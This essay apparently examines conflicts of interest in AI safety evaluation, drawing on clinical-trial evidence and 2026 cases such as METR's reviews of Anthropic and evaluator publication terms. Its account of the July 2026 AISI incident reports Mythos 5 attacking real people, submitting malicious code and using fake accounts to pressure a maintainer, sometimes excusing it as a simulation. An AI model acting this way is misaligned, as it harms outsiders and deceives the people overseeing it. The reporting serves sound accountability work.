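Medical researchers guard against slanted grading by blinding the people who judge whether patients have improved. The most direct evidence that this matters comes from trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors on the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 such trials. On average, the odds ratio from assessors who knew the treatment was 0.64 times that from blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). A lower odds ratio means a larger apparent benefit.

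Suppose half the untreated patients stay ill, and blinded assessors put a drug's odds ratio for staying ill at 0.80. About 44% of treated patients would then stay ill, a benefit of 6 percentage points. Assessors who knew which patients got the drug would report about 34%, a benefit of 16 points.

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020), a later and larger study, found a weaker effect when it compared trials that blinded their assessors with similar trials that did not. For subjective outcomes judged by an observer, the ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.08, so chance could explain the difference. The 2012 comparison is cleaner because both sets of assessors judged the same patients, but researchers who use two sets may already suspect that the outcome is easily biased. Knowing which treatment a patient received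 probably does bias subjective judgments, but nobody has established by how much.

Judging whether a model's answer would help a criminal is about as subjective as assessing the most subjective medical outcomes. A grader who knows the transcript came from a client is in the same position as the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment, who leaned towards the firm that had hired them.

### How often researchers spin null results

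Spin enters when findings are worded, after they have been graded. *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 trials in which the treatment made no significant difference to the main outcome. Spin appeared in the abstract's conclusions in 58% of them and in the title in 18%. Some researchers emphasized a secondary outcome or a subgroup with better results. Others treated "no significant difference" as proof that two treatments were equally good. Lundh and colleagues found the same mismatch between results and conclusions more often in sponsored trials.

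Spin in an abstract can make doctors rate a treatment as more beneficial. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) rewrote abstracts of cancer trials with null results to remove the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other. Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for the others (difference 0.71, 95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest, and the interval nearly reaches zero. Yet readers of the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they may have noticed a problem and still been influenced by the spin.

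Lay readers seem to be easier to sway. In similar experiments that Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) ran with patients and carers, spin in news stories about treatments raised the perceived benefit by roughly two points out of ten. More people will read a news story about an AI evaluation than the evaluation itself.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic assesses the risk that AI could take over AI research and speed it up dangerously. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, called that estimate more likely too high than too low, and then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

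METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

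Anthropic has a reasonable defence. 1.97 is less than 2, the company's own best guess was below 2, and it suspected the guess was too high. Outside review did not overturn the rating that matters most to the public, low catastrophic risk. An early-warning threshold should trip well before anything terrible can happen, so crossing it is compatible with low risk.

METR's reading still describes the evidence better. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably imagine a speed-up well below 2, perhaps 1.3 or 1.5, and won't suspect that the company thinks it may already have passed 2. Publishing the figures behind the estimate might help a competitor, but it is hard to see how admitting the doubt would.

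One check for this kind of wording is to imagine that the number had been just as far above 2 as it was below. If the indicator had implied 2.03, would Anthropic have written that AI had "already" more than doubled the speed of its research? If it would have written "about twice", then "about twice" was also the right description of 1.97.

METR's interests don't obviously explain its harsher reading. METR depends on Anthropic for access, and one of its evaluators was discussing a job there, both of which would favour a mild report. Its belief that the world needs early warnings would favour a harsher one. The two wordings differ over a gap of 0.03, which is much smaller than the uncertainty.

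#### How uncertain the speed-up is

METR published a companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 their abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks:

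| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Brinsa notes that the interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later jump, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

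Readers can't weigh all the evidence themselves because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Seeing it might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

Anthropic's factor of 2 and METR's "about twice as fast" also measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI help, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) makes clear. METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, so both "about twice as fast" and "not yet by a factor of 2" could be true. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two estimates refer to different months and AI was already helping a little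 in the earlier period.

#### The same result in other hands

The wording moved further from the measurement as others repeated it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stayed closest, naming the benchmark and adding that the cause was uncertain. The Associated Press story carried as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That is a fair short version, but it extends a finding about progress on well-specified tasks to AI development as a whole.

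Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave the speed-up as roughly 2, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3, and warned, "We are running out of time." (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR had given that range informally, as values that would not surprise it, so calling it a confidence interval makes it look calculated. The forecast may turn out to be right, but Mowshowitz added it to the finding.

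Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In its formal review, METR called this only "plausible". The dates may explain part of the difference, because METR was judging the July models in its review, while Cotra was reading an assessment of October. Still, a journalist could have found either an alarming line or a cautious one at METR in the same week.

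### METR's May review

METR had judged an earlier report more harshly in May 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

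The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, even though 40% is much higher than "very low".

The survey's wording also leaned towards reassurance. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people nevertheless chose an answer above the lowest, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It did not contact those whose answers implied little risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of these conversations. If staff follow up only the alarming answers, the number of such answers can fall but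 not rise, even if staff ask politely.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic said that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR therefore judged the claim inaccurate and proposed saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. The new wording corrects one response out of 16 and, more importantly, describes which answer participants chose rather than what they believed.

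METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

#### Grading an argument and its conclusion

METR graded each issue as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but did not affect that conclusion. A critical issue was likely to affect it. METR recorded several significant issues and no critical ones.

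The scale measures damage to the conclusion, so outside evidence can make the grade for a bad argument less severe. METR says that without such evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. A reader who saw only "no critical issues" would overestimate the report. METR reduces this risk by grading the reasoning, the information supplied and its own agreement separately. It graded the reasoning behind the main claim as having "significant issues" even though it agreed with the claim.

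METR also published two versions of the review. In the original, METR treated the miscounted answer as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence, so it dropped the issue and rated the presentation sufficient. METR advises readers to use the original, which is the right choice because a developer that can fix every flaw before anyone sees the grade will always seem to have presented its evidence well.

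#### Criticism from an evaluator that needs access

The May review shows that an evaluator can publish serious criticism of a developer it depends on for access. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it made no redactions. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been embarrassing.

However, the criticism was easier for the company to accept because the reviewers agreed with its conclusion. A company loses much less when reviewers call its model safe but its argument poor than when they call the model dangerous. Readers also cannot tell from a published review what its writers softened before publication.

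Later reviews give a little information about softening. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, discloses that Anthropic could veto or redact the text, that it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor edits but no changed conclusions. For a September test of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. These disclosures are useful, but "minor" is the evaluator's own description, and changing "about two" to "less than two" would also be a minor edit. The evaluator could remove the doubt by listing every changed sentence that states or qualifies a conclusion.

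### Two accounts of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI ran hacking tests in which AI agents attacked real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Each organisation might prefer to blame the other's work, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model.

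Each did lean that way in places. UK AISI's August *Incident Report* described "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Anthropic's first statement presented the incident as a reason for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely (quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Someone who read only that sentence might not realise that Anthropic's model had done anything wrong.

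But AISI also acknowledged that its own design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that AISI also admitted setting up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

Anthropic used much harsher language after it investigated. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it acknowledged that Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also noted that internet access had been on and the safeguards off. Those facts are convenient for Anthropic, but they are true and any fair account would include them. The change since August probably reflects new evidence as well as a change of tone.

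By October the two accounts were close. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) called the incident serious despite the lack of harm. When each party admits things against its own interest, readers can put more trust in the points on which they agree. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two accounts still differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

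#### Choosing the denominator

The incident also produced several accurate statistics that leave different impressions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs across several models and found unsanctioned actions in 10. Those 10 runs contained 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Description | Figure |
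|---|---|
| All runs with an unsanctioned action | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| Mythos 5's runs | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Other models' runs | 1 of 79 (1%) |
| Share of the actions that were Mythos 5's | 17 of 19 (89%) |

The third row depends on Mythos 5's 43 runs being among the 122, as they appear to be. A company defending Mythos 5 could quote the 8%, and a competitor could quote the 89%. The 21% is how often this model did it under these conditions, which is what most people would want to know.

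AISI had asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", as The Record reported, but some outlets used stronger wording. Tech Times UK ran the headline *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), which attributes to the AI a motive that no transcript could establish.

#### Does it count if the model thought it was a game?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, reran the scenario in simulated copies and found that Mythos 5's justifications for attacking were invalid. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and attacking imaginary people in a hacking exercise harms nobody. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

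They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe the situation is simulated. That seems right, because otherwise a model could get a lower severity grade by offering a poor excuse. But the belief will sometimes be reasonable, and a grader needs a rule for those cases before seeing whose model it is.

### A grading procedure

The registered plan should fix the severity scale and include two or three sample answers for each level. It should also settle foreseeable disputes, such as whether cheating counts as failure and whether a model's belief that it is in a simulation lowers the grade. METR's three time horizons for Sol, from 11 hours to more than 270, show how much one such rule can matter. If a threshold changes between reports, the evaluator should grade against both versions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an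 updated threshold for automated AI research among its changes, and a reader would want to know whether the July models had crossed the old one.

Next, someone outside the grading team removes the names of the model and its developer from the transcripts and mixes in transcripts from other developers' models, so that graders can't assume everything comes from the client. Experienced graders may still recognise a model's style. Asking them at the end to guess whose model produced each transcript shows how well the blinding worked. AI graders need the same precaution, because Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to favour it.

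Two people then grade every transcript without conferring. Suppose each marks 20 of 200 transcripts as harmful, and 12 of these are the same. They agree on 184 transcripts, or 92%, but two people who each marked a random 10% would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, which is only moderate agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect.

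The harm rate in this example is 6% if both graders must call an answer harmful and 14% if one is enough. A conflicted evaluator could pick either figure after seeing both. The plan should therefore specify who resolves disagreements, and the obvious choice is a third grader who also doesn't know the developer. The report should give the original grades as well as the final ones.

Finally, someone who did not write the report checks every headline claim against the data. For each claim, they find the count behind it, the total that count is a share of, how uncertain the figure is, and what it is compared with. They also look for missing answers and for cases re-examined only because the first result was unwelcome. This check would have caught the problem with Anthropic's survey in an afternoon.

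### One result in three wordings

In the invented hacking test, testers sent the model 3,000 fixed prompts with its safeguards on. Six answers reached level 2, meaning help that saves a skilled attacker hours, and none reached level 3, meaning a working attack that a beginner could run. The previous model gave 3 level 2 answers to the same prompts. Four testers then spent five days trying prompts of their choice and found one that produced a level 3 answer. When they repeated that prompt 20 times, it produced a level 3 answer 4 times.

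A reassuring summary could read: "The safeguards held in 99.8% of 3,000 tests, and no fixed prompt produced a working attack." An alarming one could read: "Harmful answers have doubled since the last model, and testers got the new one to write an attack that any beginner could use."

Every statement in both summaries is accurate. The first leaves out the open search, which found the worst result. The second presents 3 extra answers in 3,000 as a trend, although chance could easily produce that difference, and leaves out how rarely the fixed prompts worked.

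A neutral version would be: "The model gave seriously harmful answers to 6 of 3,000 fixed prompts (0.2%, 95% interval 0.07% to 0.44%). The previous model did so for 3, and the difference could be due to chance. In five days of open search, four testers found one prompt that produced a working attack in 4 of 20 repeats. The safeguards therefore do not reliably stop a beginner who has that prompt."

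The last sentence is blunt, but the evidence supports it, because an attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. A developer might still call it alarmist, but neutral wording doesn't have to fall halfway between the other two versions.

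## Escalating and publishing the findings

Suppose that a week before launch, the tester in the invented hacking test finds the prompt that produces a working attack. The tester logs it and tells the lead evaluator, who may save it for the final report because a false alarm would be embarrassing. If the lead does call the developer, the call often goes to the developer's contact for the test, who may also have to keep the launch on schedule. The contact passes the finding to engineers, who can block that prompt in an afternoon and close the ticket, although a slightly different prompt would still work.

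If somebody objects, the finding goes to a safety committee for advice and then to an executive, who decides. At OpenAI, a board committee can also delay a release. A regulator hears about the finding only if a law requires a report or somebody volunteers one, and the public hears about it only if the evaluator's contract allows disclosure.

The finding can stall without anyone hiding it. The engineers may think their fix is good enough, and the contact may assume that someone else has told the executive. At most of these steps, waiting is also the choice least likely to upset a client or a boss, so a conflict of interest can delay a finding without changing its content.

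### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

The best measurements of what happens to unwelcome findings come from American drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a drug has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, whether or not a journal has published them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the results published in medical journals. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did the same for four newer antidepressants.

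| FDA's view of the trials | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as positive despite it | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| Newer drugs, negative or questionable | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Of the 51 published trials of the older drugs, 48 (94%) were presented as positive, while in the FDA's data only 38 of 74 trials (51%) were. In the 11 recast trials, the published analysis appeared to differ from the one planned in the FDA's file, much as in outcome switching. The drugs' average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication made them look about a third more effective than they were.

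Researchers call this publication bias. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. Readers don't see the trials either way, but a contract can solve only the first problem, by requiring the sponsor to release its report. AI evaluators avoid journal rejection by publishing on their own websites.

Reporting was better for the newer drugs. In journals, 17 of 24 trials (71%) still appeared positive, compared with 15 of 30 (50%) in the FDA's files, but the drugs' benefit looked only about a fifth larger than it was. Registration and the duty to post results may have helped, but four newer drugs are too few to show which change improved reporting.

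No regulator holds a comparable set of files on frontier AI tests, so nobody can count the tests that went unpublished. For example, companies could leave METR's four-company exercise without public notice, so readers would not have known if a fifth had joined and dropped out. Publication bias could also run the other way, because an evaluator whose donors respond to alarm may write up a frightening result at length and never write up a dull one.

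### Publication clauses in trial contracts

Before a clinical trial began, its sponsor had often secured the power to hold back the results. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. It found limits on the investigators' right to publish in 40 of them (91%). In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these limits.

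In 16 of the 44 trials, the protocol also gave the sponsor access to results as they accumulated, and in another 16 the sponsor could stop the trial at any time for any reason. Gøtzsche and colleagues found similar limits on publication in protocols from 2004, so the journal editors' 2001 announcement against such control had not ended the practice.

The study covers contracts rather than behaviour, and a company may never use a veto it holds. But an investigator who knows about the veto may write more cautiously from the start, which would leave no record of interference. The same can happen with an AI evaluator whose client never uses its veto.

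### Committees that can recommend stopping a trial

Large drug trials often have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running. The investigators and the sponsor normally don't know which patients are on the new drug, but the committee can see the results for each group. It recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

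A committee monitoring a clinical trial needs a rule for how strong the evidence must be before it stops the trial. If it checked the data five times and stopped whenever a difference reached 5% significance, it would stop about 14% of trials of a drug that did nothing. Committees therefore demand much stronger evidence of benefit at early checks. They usually accept weaker evidence of harm, because failing to detect a real harm can kill patients, which is worse than the money lost to a false alarm.

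The system worked well for torcetrapib, a heart drug on which Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million. In December 2006 the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients reported 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 among the others. If the drug had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have occurred by chance about 1% of the time. Pfizer immediately stopped the trial and abandoned the drug, days after promoting it to investors.

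Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, is the usual counterexample. In a trial comparing it with naproxen, an older painkiller, the monitoring committee saw that nearly twice as many patients had died or had serious heart problems on Vioxx as on naproxen, but let the trial finish. *What Have We Learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reports that the committee chair's family held about $70,000 of Merck shares and that Merck gave the chair a consulting contract two weeks before the trial ended. Nobody has shown that the shares or the contract affected the decision. There was also a respectable argument for continuing, since naproxen might have been protecting patients' hearts. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

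These committees have other weaknesses. The sponsor usually appoints and pays them, and it can reject their advice. They work in secret because leaked results could ruin a trial, so outsiders may never learn that a committee recommended stopping. Stopping a trial early because the treatment appears to work also exaggerates the treatment's benefit. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared trials stopped for this reason with completed trials of the same question. If the completed trials found that a drug cut the risk of a heart attack by 20%, the ones stopped early would typically have put the cut at about 43%.

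Even so, AI companies could copy the order in which drug trial results are shared. A monitoring committee sees bad results before the people who will sell the drug do. In AI testing, the developer's own staff often see them first, and they can settle on an explanation before any board member hears about the finding.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators publish

Anthropic had the right to veto several of METR's earlier reviews but has since given up that right for METR's embedded team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot block the team's reports. It can still require METR to remove some sensitive material, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's four assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.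 OpenAI had earlier included time to fix problems before publication in its principles for outside assessors, as *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September.

The table compares three arrangements whose terms the evaluators have described in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
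| What the evaluator can say about it | That redactions happened, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other main limit | The company can decline requests for data | Staff statements need the company's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

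Apollo's ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable is the most useful of these terms, though it is hard to enforce. Unfavourable findings about an unreleased model nearly always depend on confidential information, so a company that wanted to remove one could legitimately cite confidentiality. The evaluator's right to describe the effect of a redaction is a better protection, since it lets readers see when a redaction suits the company.

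Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't include an engineer's remark that a safety test was broken in its report unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and from engineers who are wrong, but it is more restrictive than it looks because an engineer's remark is often the only clue to a problem that nobody wrote down.

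Assessors' contact with OpenAI staff is also limited. NPR reports that if an employee not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, its team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that the field has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

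That reply addresses the complaint about interviews better than the one about escalation. An assessor who knows whom to ask for can request a meeting. But an employee who thinks a manager is withholding a finding cannot approach the assessor without the company knowing, and this is the employee who would most want to keep the contact private.

#### A route to OpenAI's board

Transluce has the clearest route for escalating concerns. Disputes about access or redactions go first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can also take concerns to the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, so people who aren't responsible for a launch will have the whole report, much as the FDA held the full set of antidepressant trials.

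The route matters more because the agreement bars Transluce from publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce's team will have access to at least one. If the worst behaviour appears in such a model, the committee may be the only body outside the product team that ever reads about it, and the committee is still part of OpenAI. The rule will also tend to make a public report more reassuring than the assessment as a whole, because the report can cover only released models, which have usually been through more safety work.

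OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. This is good practice for any evaluator, because refused access produces no findings, and so no redactions to show readers that something is missing.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic tested these arrangements on a subject that Anthropic had strong reasons to keep private, the pace of its research. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use.

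As usual, METR took free tokens but no payment, and used the tokens mostly to analyse data. The evaluator who had been in talks about a job at Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. Brinsa notes that METR never asked to use the unreleased models, so the assessment rests on records and interviews. The access still exceeded METR's expectations.

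METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report came out under the same redaction terms, but in that review METR was able to describe every redaction that affected its conclusions.

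Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged in a post quoted by the Associated Press that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster.

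This reason is better than most, because Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down and publishing a guide to faster research would be inconsistent with that. But the same reason could justify redacting almost anything informative about why research is speeding up, and such redactions protect the company's commercial lead as much as they protect the public. Readers can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. METR had seen the material and could judge this better, but it recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. It also wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

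Readers know all this only because METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, METR would have published the same conclusions with less evidence, and most readers would have blamed it for the gaps.

The notes also help readers compare reports. At the top of its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, METR says that none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That statement gives readers more reason to rely on this report than on the November assessment, even though METR wrote both. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had gone further by assessing the company's redactions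 against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the public reasons for them.

Separately from the redactions, Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the work. The check would have covered how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. METR had not reached any conclusion on the question, so Anthropic doesn't appear to have suppressed a bad result. But the split would have interested anyone judging the company's priorities, and readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it.

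METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator with less money or a weaker reputation might have kept quiet about them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Findings can also leave a company through its employees. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared information with METR. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* report that the company said on 9 October that an internal investigation had found violations of its rules for handling sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust". The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety,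 according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the three shared and what permission they had. A company is entitled to dismiss someone for passing on trade secrets that have no bearing on safety, even to a trustworthy recipient, but the dismissals look much worse if the material concerned a risk the company was neglecting. The same document could contain both trade secrets and information about such a risk, since an account of how a model misbehaves during training usually reveals something about the training.

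Whatever the facts were, the dismissals probably discouraged other employees from talking to evaluators. People who read that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders will stop replying to emails rather than study the information policy. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors, published the following month, include rules on employee discussions and attestation, which at least give staff an approved way to talk. It would help to add a list of subjects that any employee may raise with an assessor without asking first, such as a skipped safety test or an unanswered warning.

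### Safe harbours for outside testers

Researchers who test a model uninvited have no contract with its developer, so the developer can't redact their reports, but it can close their accounts or sue them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review which found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Their terms of service prohibited jailbreaking, even by someone checking for threats to national security. Most of the large companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

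"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow set rules for reporting what they find. Companies would agree not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. The idea is modelled on software security, where many firms already promise not to sue and the US Department of Justice has said it won't prosecute good-faith research.

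The main objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. A company can't tell from a single conversation whether someone asking for malware is testing the model or plans to use the malware. Registering researchers in advance would help, but if the company runs the register, it can turn away its critics. A university or government institute could vet applicants instead. The company could keep the right to suspend an account during a real emergency, and the researcher could appeal to an outside body.

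A safe harbour against lawsuits over terms of service would do little for evaluators under contract, who are bound by a confidentiality clause and risk not being invited to run the next test. California's whistleblower rules for frontier AI probably don't protect them either, because the rules cover a developer's own staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. A law that gave contracted evaluators the same protection when they report a serious danger to a regulator would close this gap without requiring any company to let strangers attack its models.

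### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

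These reporting duties cover incidents, and most red-team findings aren't incidents. California's definition includes deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not when the deception happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

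The exclusion is sensible, since otherwise a company would have to file a report every time a red-teamer succeeded, and some companies would test less. But the company in the invented test would not have to report the working attack to any regulator before launch. Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders during AISI's tests in July might not have required a report either, because AISI found no evidence of harm and the model was deceiving a software maintainer rather than Anthropic.

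Reports under California's law are also exempt from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised summaries once a year, so a filing alerts the regulator but gives the public little information. The law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and an evaluator could in principle use this channel if a developer failed to report one. The evaluator and developer should settle in advance, in their contract, whether a confidentiality agreement would prevent this.

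The audit laws won't fill the gap, because an annual audit comes too late for a problem found a week before launch. For now, what happens to such a finding depends almost entirely on what the evaluator and developer agreed beforehand.

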